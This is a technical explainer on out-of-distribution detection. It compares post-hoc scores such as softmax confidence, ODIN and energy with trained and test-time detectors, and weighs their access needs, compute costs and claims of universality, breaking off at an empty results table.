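# Data-centric and model-centric out-of-distribution detection: retraining cost and universality

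## What out-of-distribution detection is, and three ways to add it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike those a machine-learning model learned to handle. A classifier of animal photographs will eventually receive a photograph of a car, and a model that predicts molecular properties will receive a molecule whose chemical scaffold was absent from its training data. Both models will still return a prediction. An OOD detector computes a score for each input, and when the score is high enough, the system can discard the prediction and hand the case to a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of why this matters: a diagnostic system may mistake an unknown disease for a familiar one, and a self-driving car should return control to a human in a scene outside its training.

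Research on the problem in deep learning goes back only about a decade. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple baseline in 2016 that uses the classifier's confidence as the warning signal, and hundreds of papers have followed. For someone who already has a working model, some methods require training a new network. Others leave the existing network unchanged, and their developers often argue that this should make the method work more widely. Whether that follows depends on details explained below.

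Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging unfamiliar inputs. It differs from OOD generalisation, which means answering correctly on those inputs, and from misclassification detection, which means finding wrong answers on ordinary inputs.

### Why a classifier can be confident about an input from no known class

Most neural-network classifiers compute a prediction in two steps. The earlier layers convert the input into a list of numbers, the features, and the final layer converts the features into one number per class. These per-class numbers are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

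$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction, and that largest $p_k$ is the confidence.

The probabilities over the $K$ known classes always sum to one, with no option for "none of these". *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) describes a classifier that maps the whole space of candidate inputs $\mathcal{A}$ to the labels $1, \dots, K$, but whose training covers only a subset $\mathcal{I}$. The classifier still produces an output for inputs outside $\mathcal{I}$, and ordinary training does not directly push that output toward low confidence.

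*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cat-and-dog classifier can fail when given an image of an airplane. Training favours features that separate cats from dogs. If the airplane shares one of the features that distinguish dogs, the classifier can label it a dog with high confidence, though it looks like neither animal. The confidence measures how clearly one known class beats the other, not whether the input belongs to either.

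Li and colleagues also trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on airplanes, cats and trucks, and then ran it on images of dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped heavily with those of the cats. This makes sense, because the network can tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart without the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. The information a detector needs may therefore be lost before the detector runs.

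*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a more extreme version of the same problem for networks that use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outward, and beyond some point its path stays inside a single region, where the logits change at constant rates. For almost every starting $x$, one logit eventually exceeds all the others by a gap that keeps widening, so the confidence tends to 1. (With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives 73% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives more than 99.99%.)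 The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in that region, which holds for practically any trained network.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded between 0 and 1, so its importance for real inputs is less clear. The result also depends on the architecture. They prove that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from those examples. For ReLU networks, the theorem does rule out fixing the overconfidence by rescaling the softmax output, at least when inputs are unbounded.

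### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the population that the model's developers trained it to handle. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside that population, and what counts as "outside" has to be specified for each application. *OpenOOD* (2022), which presents a benchmark for comparing detectors, includes this requirement in its definition of the task.

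Whether an input counts as OOD can depend on what the detector is meant to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an input that belongs to a known class but comes from a new domain. For example, a familiar type of molecule might come from an unfamiliar collection. That molecule is ID if the detector is meant to find new classes, but OOD if it is meant to find anything from a new source. No detector can be right under both definitions, so evaluators have to choose one before they measure anything.

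In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the benchmark's successor, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) attempt a general definition. One distribution is OOD relative to another if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region holds at least that share and essentially none of the other's probability. Two overlapping bell curves would fail this test. The definition concerns pairs of an input and its label, so car photographs pass against a dataset of animals, where a car labelled "car" never occurs. But a detector receives only the input, and two classes that are perfectly separate as input-label pairs can still look nearly alike as pictures.

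A semantic shift introduces new classes, and most detection work on images targets this kind of shift. A covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes how they look, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones, cartoons replace photographs, or images become noisy. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID, reasoning that a classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. They use the term "full-spectrum detection" for the harder test in which a detector must accept covariate-shifted images and still reject new classes. This convention is reasonable, but an operator who wants to know when a camera is failing would need a detector that flags the blurry images.

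Near-OOD inputs closely resemble ID data, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. When it is the ID data, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects, as near-OOD data, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD data. *OpenOOD* had earlier based the distinction on the kinds of shift, with near-OOD data changing only the classes and far-OOD data also changing the style in an obvious way.

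That works less well for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes are so diverse that it is hard to say what does or does not resemble them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. This is practical, but it makes "near-OOD is harder" true by construction, and a detector that works on new principles might do badly on a different set of inputs.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of quality

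A detector gives each input $x$ an OOD score $S(x)$, where higher means more likely OOD, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$ the detector flags the input, and otherwise it accepts it. One minus the softmax confidence is about the simplest score there is. (Many papers use the confidence itself, so that higher means more likely ID. Reversing the sign converts one convention to the other.)

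Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four OOD inputs score 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. No threshold classifies all eight correctly. A threshold of 4.5 accepts every ID input but misses the OOD input at 3.5. Lowering the threshold to 3.25 catches all four OOD inputs but also flags the ID input at 4.

A detector can easily score well on a measure that counts only one kind of error while making many errors of the other kind. Zhang and colleagues' formal objective is to minimise "open space risk", the OOD share of what the detector accepts, with the ID and OOD populations weighted equally. In the example, a threshold of 3.25 brings this risk to zero. So does a threshold of 1.5, which is too strict to be useful because it accepts only one ID input. In practice, researchers mostly report other measures.

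The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The example has four OOD and four ID inputs, which make 16 pairs. The OOD scores 5, 6 and 7 are each higher than all four ID scores, so the OOD input scores higher in 12 pairs. The OOD score 3.5 is higher than the ID scores 1, 2 and 3 but lower than 4, which adds three more. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 94%, compared with 50% for chance.

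FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must lie above 4. The detector then also accepts the OOD input at 3.5, which makes FPR95 25% even though AUROC is 94%.

Published FPR95 figures should be read with care because the metric is defined in two directions. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their version is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Both versions give 25% in the example, but they differ if the OOD score of 3.5 is changed to 2.5. A threshold above 4 still misses one OOD input in four, so FPR95 as defined above stays at 25%. But catching that input now requires flagging the ID inputs at 3 and 4, so Zhang and colleagues' version rises to 50%.

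*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) reports that plain softmax confidence, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data, had an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD inputs and 85.2% on far-OOD inputs. In Li and colleagues' experiment with dogs, a detector that measured distances between features reached 53.7%, hardly better than chance.

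### Three routes to a detector

The distinction between three ways of adding detection comes from work on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges; in a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. It can be stored as an adjacency matrix $A$, which records which nodes share an edge, and a matrix $X$ with one row of features per node. A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it by combining it with its neighbours' lists, a process called message passing. To classify a whole graph, the network pools the node lists into one, and a final layer converts that into logits. Detection can target single nodes, such as an odd transaction in a payment network, or entire graphs, such as an unfamiliar molecule. Cai and colleagues point out that an OOD graph can consist wholly of familiar node types in an unfamiliar arrangement,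 and that pooling may obscure the difference a detector needs. The resulting failure is similar to the one for images. According to *From Subtle to Significant* (2026), a trained GNN tends to place OOD graphs among the ID ones in its feature space.

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *GOODAT*, contrast three ways to add OOD detection. Most GNN-based methods train a detector network on the training data, often from scratch. A data-modification method instead freezes the working network's weights and learns a change to the data. Their example is AAGOD (Guo and colleagues, 2023), which trains a small auxiliary network to adjust the adjacency matrices of the training graphs so that ID and OOD graphs are easier to separate. GOODAT, the method Wang and colleagues propose, also leaves the working network unchanged but needs only the incoming test graphs. It learns a mask that picks out an informative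 part of each one.

Wang and colleagues object to the older methods because training another GNN takes substantial computation, and because the methods need access that may not be available. A platform may keep a model's architecture private, so outsiders cannot modify it. The original training data may also be unavailable, as in federated learning, where the data stay with many separate owners. The older methods cannot run at all in such settings, a problem the paper calls "limited universality".

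AAGOD leaves the GNN's weights alone and fits only its small module, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the complaint about heavy retraining applies mostly to trained detectors. Both AAGOD and trained detectors do need training data. GOODAT fits its mask by gradient descent on losses computed from the frozen network's internal representations, so it needs computation at test time and more access than a service that returns only predictions would allow.

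The picture also has no obvious place for the option that takes the least compute, a fixed formula such as softmax confidence applied to a frozen model. Lu and colleagues instead classify methods by whether they may modify or retrain the model, calling those that may "training-driven" and the rest "training-agnostic". They divide the training-agnostic methods into post-hoc scores, which only apply a formula, and methods that use the test inputs to improve detection. Both kinds are test-time methods in the broad sense that they need no training run before deployment. GOODAT does test-time learning, since it fits something to unlabelled test inputs. *From Subtle to Significant* takes the same approach but argues that earlier methods learn from each test graph in one pass when they could refine the result repeatedly.

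Sorting methods by whether they retrain the model leaves out whether they need data. The Mahalanobis score, for example, is a popular post-hoc measure of how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes. It requires the average feature vector of each class and a covariance matrix, both computed from the training set or similar data. So a method can avoid retraining and still be useless to someone who has the model but not the data.

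### Two meanings of "data-centric"

Wang and colleagues describe both AAGOD and GOODAT as "data-centric", but a data-centric method may still require retraining. In the general sense surveyed in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), the term covers systematic work on data at any stage of a system's life. It includes collecting and augmenting training data, which helps only if someone then trains a model on the result. It also includes engineering the inputs to a finished model, such as improving a language model's prompts without changing the model.

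Researchers who work on OOD detection for graphs tend to use "data-centric" to mean acting on the data while the model stays frozen. But *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts any manipulation of the input graphs as data-centric, including augmentation during training. That survey is mainly about accurate prediction under shift rather than detection.

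In image work, methods called "data-centric" often involve retraining. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for its own approach, which generates images that resemble the ID classes without belonging to them, then trains a classifier to tell those images from the ID ones. Yoon and colleagues likewise apply the label to methods that corrupt ID images to produce outliers for training, and compare their own image generator with these methods. They took about 8.1 hours to generate 200,000 images and about five more to train a classifier from scratch with them, compared with roughly four for ordinary training. For ImageNet-1K, they instead fine-tuned an existing classifier in about an hour on eight A100 GPUs. That may well be acceptable, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it doesn't help someone who must leave the model as it is.

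## Taking stock of access, compute and the generality needed

A hospital that buys a model for reading CT scans may receive little more than the software. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) describes how the hospital's options depend on what it can access. If it knows the training data, it can assemble scans that differ from that data and test the model on them. If it has the weights, it can use methods such as the Mahalanobis distance. If the software returns only softmax confidence, the hospital can use that as a score, but this score has limited accuracy on natural images and does much worse in medical segmentation, where a model outlines structures in a scan.

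Computing the Mahalanobis distance requires training data as well as the model's weights. Requirements like this are easy to miss, so an operator should list what is available before looking at methods.

### An inventory of access

If a model returns only a label, no score formula applies, but the operator can still alter the input slightly and count how often the label changes. If it returns probabilities, the operator can compute the softmax confidence or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

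Logits carry one more piece of information. With the softmax formula, the logarithm of a probability is

$$\log p_k = f_k - \log \sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}$$

The last term is the same for every class, and the probabilities don't determine it. For example, the logits (10, 8) and (2, 0) both give probabilities of 88% and 12%, but the last term is about 10.1 for the first pair and 2.1 for the second. Energy, a popular post-hoc score, uses this term, so it needs logits.

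In *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*, Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) list temperature scaling among the techniques that need logits, so they rule it out when a service returns only probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. But one can get the same result from the probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to one, provided that the service returns all of them with enough digits.

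Features allow distance-based scores, and gradients allow methods that measure how the output changes when the input or the weights change slightly. Anyone who can run the network from its weights can compute both. Some models, such as image encoders trained without class labels, have features but no logits. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) proposes a score for these models, based on how densely ID examples fill the feature space around an input. On strongly shifted data, the score reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.90 for the best scores that use a classifier. The scores were computed on different backbones, so the gap cannot be attributed to logits alone.

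The operator should look for the original training set or, failing that, a sample of ordinary inputs from the same population. The Mahalanobis distance needs class labels for these examples because it uses an average for each class. The k-nearest-neighbours score, which measures the distance to the closest stored examples, needs no labels. Some trained detectors also need auxiliary outliers, which are real or generated examples that stand in for OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) used 300,000 outlier images for one such method, six times the number of training images in its ID dataset, CIFAR-100.

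The last things to check are the test inputs and the time allowed for an answer. A post-hoc score is computed from each input alone, but test-time learning usually uses many inputs. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) present DART, which keeps one running average of the features of apparently ID inputs and another for apparently OOD inputs. They tested it mostly on batches of 200 inputs, half of them OOD. At one request per second, a batch of that size takes more than three minutes to fill.

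DART's performance also depends on the share of OOD inputs in each batch. With ImageNet as the ID data and photographs of plants and animals as the OOD data, its AUROC was 96.5% when half of each batch was OOD, but only 70.3% when a tenth was. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the averages more slowly raised the second figure to 96.2%. But it's unclear how a live system would obtain balanced batches without already knowing which inputs are OOD.

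The table shows what each route typically needs.

| Route | Access to the model | Data | Work before deployment | Work per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc score on outputs | Probabilities or logits | None for the score itself | None | Almost none |
| Post-hoc score on features | Features, sometimes weights | Often training data or stored statistics, sometimes with class labels | Often one pass over the data | Small to large |
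| Post-hoc score with gradients | Gradients | None for the score itself | Tuning a few settings | Extra runs of the network |
| Data modification | Features, and gradients during fitting | Training data | Fitting a small module | Applying the module |
| Trained detector | Permission to train or fine-tune a network | Training data, sometimes auxiliary outliers | A training run | Usually small |
| Test-time learning | Features, often gradients | Unlabelled test inputs, sometimes training statistics | None, or a short warm-up | Fitting or updating during use |

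Every row also requires a threshold. An operator who wants to accept 95% of ID inputs needs some ID inputs to set it.

### Frozen weights can still require training data

Lee and colleagues measured the overhead that several detectors add to a ResNet-50 network with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. Their baseline is one forward pass, an ordinary run of the network from input to output.

| Method | Extra computation, relative to one forward pass | Stored data |
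|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Under 0.0001% | None |
| DART | 0.02% | 0.04 MB of running averages from test inputs |
| ViM | 0.06% | 8.6 MB of statistics from training features |
| k-nearest neighbours | 64% | 10.5 GB of training features |
| Mahalanobis++ | 113% | 25 MB of class averages and covariances |
| ODIN | 300% | Almost none |

None of these methods requires retraining the network, but three of them need the training set. The k-nearest-neighbours score stores 2,048 numbers for each of about 1.28 million training images, or 10.5 GB at four bytes per number. Mahalanobis++, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that first rescales the features to equal length, stores only 1,000 class averages and a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which together take 25 MB. A developer who can't release the training images could perhaps ship these statistics with the model. Users without access to the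 training data may therefore still be able to use Mahalanobis++, so it's worth asking the developer for them.

Data from a different sample would have given different scores. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this by redrawing a detector's reference examples 200 times and recording how much the score of a fixed input moved. For a detector that measures the distance to the nearest class average, the standard deviation of the score is approximately

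$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of reference examples in that class and $\sigma$ is the spread of the class along the direction from its average to the input. (The full formula has a second term for detectors that also use an average over all classes.) It explained 82% to 97% of the variation they observed.

Quadrupling the number of examples therefore halves the instability. One of their datasets, a collection of skin-lesion images, has 80 reference examples in its rarest class and 4,693 in its most common. If the two classes were equally spread out, scores near the rarest class would vary about 7.7 times as much as scores near the most common one. An operator with a small reference sample should check the count for the rarest class as well as the total.

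Other post-hoc methods need less data. *TriScore* (2026) combines three signals from a frozen classifier and uses no outliers, but it calibrates them on a held-out set of ID images, which must resemble the ID images that arrive after deployment. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ClaFR, which needs no training data. It uses the final layer's weights to find the main directions in feature space that the classifier uses, then measures how much of an input's feature vector lies along them. A company that has deleted its training set for privacy reasons can therefore use ClaFR, but a customer who sees only the model's outputs cannot.

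### Training-driven and training-agnostic methods

The survey by Lu and colleagues subdivides both training-driven and training-agnostic methods. Some training-driven methods train on ID data alone, and others also use OOD data. Training-agnostic methods are classed as test-time adaptive if they use information shared among test inputs, and as post-hoc otherwise. The survey covers methods that use large pretrained models separately and groups them by whether they use no ID examples (only the class names), a few, or all of them.

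Much of this matches the three routes. Trained detectors are training-driven, while post-hoc scores and test-time learning are training-agnostic. But training-agnostic methods can still change the model. Lu and colleagues include test-time adaptive methods that update the network's weights on unlabelled test data, and separate these from methods such as GOODAT, which leave the network unchanged. Of these two kinds, an operator who must not change the model can use only the second.

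AAGOD is harder to classify. It doesn't retrain the model, so it is not training-driven in that sense, but it requires fitting before deployment, so it is neither a fixed formula nor a method that adapts to test inputs. Fine-tuning is also hard to classify because Lu and colleagues give two versions of their criterion, one based on whether the method may modify the model and the other on whether it needs to control pre-training. Someone who downloads a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on outliers modifies the model but had no control over its pre-training.

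Gupta and colleagues instead sort detectors by whether they do their work during training, in a calibration step afterwards, or only at inference. This puts the Mahalanobis distance (calibration) and softmax confidence (inference) in different groups, which is useful for someone without training data. The scheme has no separate group for methods that learn from test inputs. Neither classification replaces the inventory when choosing a method, but the one based on timing better reflects how the costs arise.

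### What a detector costs over its lifetime

A simple formula covers the computing cost:

$$\text{total cost} = M \times U \times F + Q \times c$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $U$ is the number of times each model must be fitted (including the first), $F$ is the compute per fit, $Q$ is the total number of queries, and $c$ is the extra compute per query.

In an example with invented numbers, a trained detector needs 50 GPU-hours per fit and adds almost no compute to each query, while test-time learning needs no fit but adds 0.02 GPU-seconds per query. Fifty GPU-hours is 180,000 GPU-seconds, which is what test-time learning adds over 9 million queries. The trained detector therefore uses less compute only if it handles more than about 9 million queries per fit.

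| Models | Fits per model per year | Yearly cost of fitting | Break-even queries per year, all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 GPU-hours | 9 million |
| 1 | 12 | 600 GPU-hours | 108 million |
| 5 | 1 | 250 GPU-hours | 45 million |
| 5 | 12 | 3,000 GPU-hours | 540 million |

A service with one model and 100,000 queries a day handles 36.5 million queries a year, so test-time learning would use about 203 GPU-hours. That is four times the compute for a single fit, but only a third of the compute for twelve. If the service runs five such models, each with the same traffic, both totals rise fivefold and the ratios don't change. Extra models favour test-time learning only when they split the existing traffic.

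The break-even point is also sensitive to $F$. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier in about eight GPU-hours, not counting the generation of outlier images. With that value of $F$, the break-even point would fall to 1.44 million queries per fit.

Model updates also affect calibrated scores. Gupta and colleagues studied models that learn new classes in stages and note that detectors such as the Mahalanobis distance need recalibration after every stage because the features change. One calibration usually takes little compute compared with a training run, but someone has to keep the data and repeat the work. Softmax confidence doesn't need refitting, though its threshold may need to change.

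The argument that retraining takes too much compute is almost as old as deep OOD detection. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, argues that retraining on examples of OOD inputs would be intractable because the possible inputs are endless. I think this is too strong, or at least it doesn't apply to later methods. As Lu and colleagues explain, auxiliary outliers are supposed to help a detector generalise to anomalies it hasn't seen, so they needn't cover every case. ODIN also adds a second forward pass and a backward pass, which computes gradients, to every query. On a busy service, this could eventually take more compute than the retraining it avoids.

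The formula leaves out several burdens that can outweigh the GPU bill. One is the work of collecting outliers and checking that no ID examples are mixed in. Another is lost ID accuracy, which Lee and colleagues mention as a possible side effect of trained detectors. If accuracy fell by half a percentage point, again an invented figure, 9 million ID queries would produce 45,000 more wrong answers.

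A changed model may also need revalidation, which in a hospital could be the largest expense. If the model is frozen, its predictions stay the same, so the operator only has to validate the decision to accept or reject them. Test-time learning keeps the classifier fixed but continues to change the detector after deployment, so a test the detector passed in January doesn't show how it will behave in June.

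### Five meanings of "universal"

Repeated fitting takes compute, which is one reason to want a universal method, meaning one that works widely without refitting. But a method can be universal across backbones, training recipes, kinds of OOD input, data types or levels of access, and papers often show one of these while implying more. It also matters whether "works" means that the method can run or that it still detects OOD inputs well.

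Backbones differ in how they arrange their features. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud, but a network can classify well without producing such clouds. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two image networks, ViT-Tiny and Swin-T, on the same dataset. A version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers had an average AUROC of 88.4% on ViT-Tiny and 45.5%, worse than chance, on Swin-T. With this problem in mind, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) tested their score on nine architectures in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and described it as a step towards a "universally applicable solution".

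Even testing a score on nine architectures would not show whether it works with other training recipes. The same architecture can produce different features and confidences when trained with heavy augmentation or with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 models and reports that many of the detectors perform worse when the training departs from a standard recipe.

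The ranking of OOD detection methods can reverse when the OOD inputs change, even if the model stays the same. In the ClaFR experiments with a ResNet-50, the post-hoc score ASH reached 95.2% AUROC on photographs of plants and animals, compared with 84.6% for ViM. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fall outside ImageNet's classes but look about as complex as ImageNet's own images, ViM reached 76.7% and ASH 70.9%. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) conclude in *CORE* that no single method performs consistently across architectures and datasets.

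Some methods cannot run on a new type of data. Softmax confidence works on any classifier, whether it takes images, text or molecules, but GOODAT's mask acts on an adjacency matrix, which a photograph doesn't have. One of *TriScore*'s signals measures how much a prediction changes under mild alterations that should not affect the label. Such alterations are easy to find for photographs, but changing one bond in a molecule may turn it into a different substance.

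Universality across levels of access means that a method still works when the operator can see less of the model. Wang and colleagues criticise older graph detectors for lacking this, and GOODAT does remove the need for training data. They also describe GOODAT as applicable to any well-trained graph network, which is a claim about backbones, but all their experiments used one architecture, GIN. Elsewhere they use "universality" to refer to GOODAT's good results on graph anomaly detection, which concerns the kind of input to be detected.

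Methods that need less access to the model can also require more queries per input. MixDiff, proposed by Lee, Byun and colleagues, needs only a model's inputs and outputs and a few labelled ID examples. It blends the new image with some auxiliary images, does the same to known images of the predicted class, and compares how the outputs change. With three auxiliary images and one blending ratio, each new input takes four queries instead of one, which raises the cost if the service charges by the query.

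A method that needs no retraining is easier to apply to many models, but it may not detect OOD inputs well on them. Softmax confidence can be computed for almost any classifier, yet Yoon and colleagues' ImageNet results show that it is far from reliable on near-OOD inputs. A trained detector's weights belong to one model, but its training procedure may work for many backbones and data types if the detector is retrained for each.

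## Scoring inputs with the model as it stands

A post-hoc score takes the least compute to try first because it needs no training run. An operator can try several formulas, which fail in different ways, before considering a method that needs more compute.

### Softmax confidence

The simplest score is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Suppose a three-class classifier produces the logits (6, 1, 0) for one input and (2, 1.5, 1.2) for another. The top probabilities are 0.991 and 0.486. Subtracting each from 1 gives OOD scores of 0.009 and 0.514, so the second input looks more likely to be OOD. The score uses only the top probability, which the model computes anyway.

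Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier's confidence is misleading as a number but can still be useful for ranking inputs. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so the AUROC was 90%. An operator should therefore set the threshold from the scores of ID inputs rather than assume that 91% confidence is safe.

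The ranking gets worse when the OOD inputs resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles, and the AUROC was 80% on words from tweets but 61% on words from blogs, which are closer to newspaper prose. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls the method a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

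### ODIN: temperature and a small push

Softmax confidence barely changes once one logit is far above the others. Logits of (6, 1, 0) give 0.991 and logits of (12, 1, 0) give 0.99998, though the second lead is more than twice as large. ODIN reduces this saturation by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r/T}}$$

When $T$ is large, the exponentials are almost linear, and the top probability is approximately

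$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar f}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit. Ranking inputs by this probability is nearly the same as ranking them by the gap between the top logit and the average. At $T = 1000$ the first two example inputs have top probabilities of 0.33456 and 0.33348. These look almost identical, but a detector needs only their order.

ODIN then changes the input slightly:

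$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. Each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence in that class. For a small $\varepsilon$, the log of the confidence rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so this perturbation helps if confidence changes more steeply around ID images than around OOD ones. The final score is $1 - \max_k p_k(\tilde x;T)$. The perturbation needs gradients and is why ODIN takes two extra passes per query.

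In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped Tiny ImageNet images. For a Wide ResNet tested on the same images, ODIN reduced it only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Both results depend on settings tuned with OOD data. The experimenters tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test dataset. An operator who doesn't know what OOD inputs will arrive can't repeat this procedure. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that it gives a different $\varepsilon$ for each OOD dataset, and proposes a way to choose $\varepsilon$ without OOD data. Some later descriptions of ODIN omit this use of OOD data. *Igeood* (2022), for example, describes the tuning as needing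 no prior knowledge of the test OOD data.

*Enhancing The Reliability* reports that the choice of tuning images appears not to matter, but later tests are less encouraging. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, when Zhang and colleagues tuned each method on OOD classes absent from the test, ODIN's AUROC on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, below the 88.0% for plain softmax confidence. They also left out two of ODIN's original test sets, resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the scene collection LSUN, because obvious artefacts made those images trivial to detect.

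### Energy, and what happens when every logit rises

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the overall size of the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k}$$

Inputs with higher energy are more likely to be OOD, so the formula's sign doesn't need to be flipped. The full version also has a temperature, which is normally set to 1. The score takes almost no computation and has nothing to tune.

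The probabilities don't determine the logarithm, called the log-sum-exp, so computing energy requires the logits. For the logits (6, 1, 0), the log-sum-exp is 6.01, so the energy is −6.01. For (2, 1.5, 1.2), it is 2.72, so the energy is −2.72. The second input is more likely OOD according to both energy and softmax confidence.

Adding 3 to every logit in the first case gives (9, 4, 3). The classifier's prediction and its top probability of 0.991 don't change, but the log-sum-exp rises to 9.01 and the energy falls to −9.01, so by its energy score the input looks much more typical of the training data.

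This extra information can be useful. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a network's confidence is 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on an OOD photograph of a house number. The energies are −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. Over six OOD datasets, energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC improved by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC got worse on textures and house numbers.

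But the ordinary classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly determine the amount added to every logit. If that amount is the same for all inputs, the ranking stays the same and only the threshold has to change. If the amount varies between inputs, the ranking can change too. Adding 4 to each of the logits (2, 1.5, 1.2) lowers that input's energy to −6.72, below the −6.01 of the confident input, although its top probability is still only 0.486. An energy threshold from one model is therefore meaningless for another, even if the two make identical predictions.

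The classification loss alone doesn't determine the density of the inputs, which weakens one of the theoretical arguments for energy. Liu and colleagues describe the score as aligned with that density. If $e^{f_k(x)}$ is proportional to the joint density of input $x$ and class $k$, summing over classes gives the input density up to a constant factor, and energy is the negative logarithm of that density plus a constant. But adding the same function of $x$ to all the logits can change the implied density while leaving the class probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

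Their other argument concerns what training does to the logits, and it holds up better. For an input whose correct class is $y$, a small gradient step of size $\eta$, taken directly on the logits, changes the log-sum-exp by about

$$\eta\left(p_y - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2\right)$$

This is never negative when the correct class already has the highest probability, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest $p_k$. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of ID inputs that the network classifies correctly. It can also change the energy of OOD inputs, since the same weights produce their logits, but this argument doesn't show in which direction.

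*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) shows how badly both scores can do on a practical task. Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases, and the model reached a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. The table gives the AUROC on three kinds of OOD image.

| Score | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
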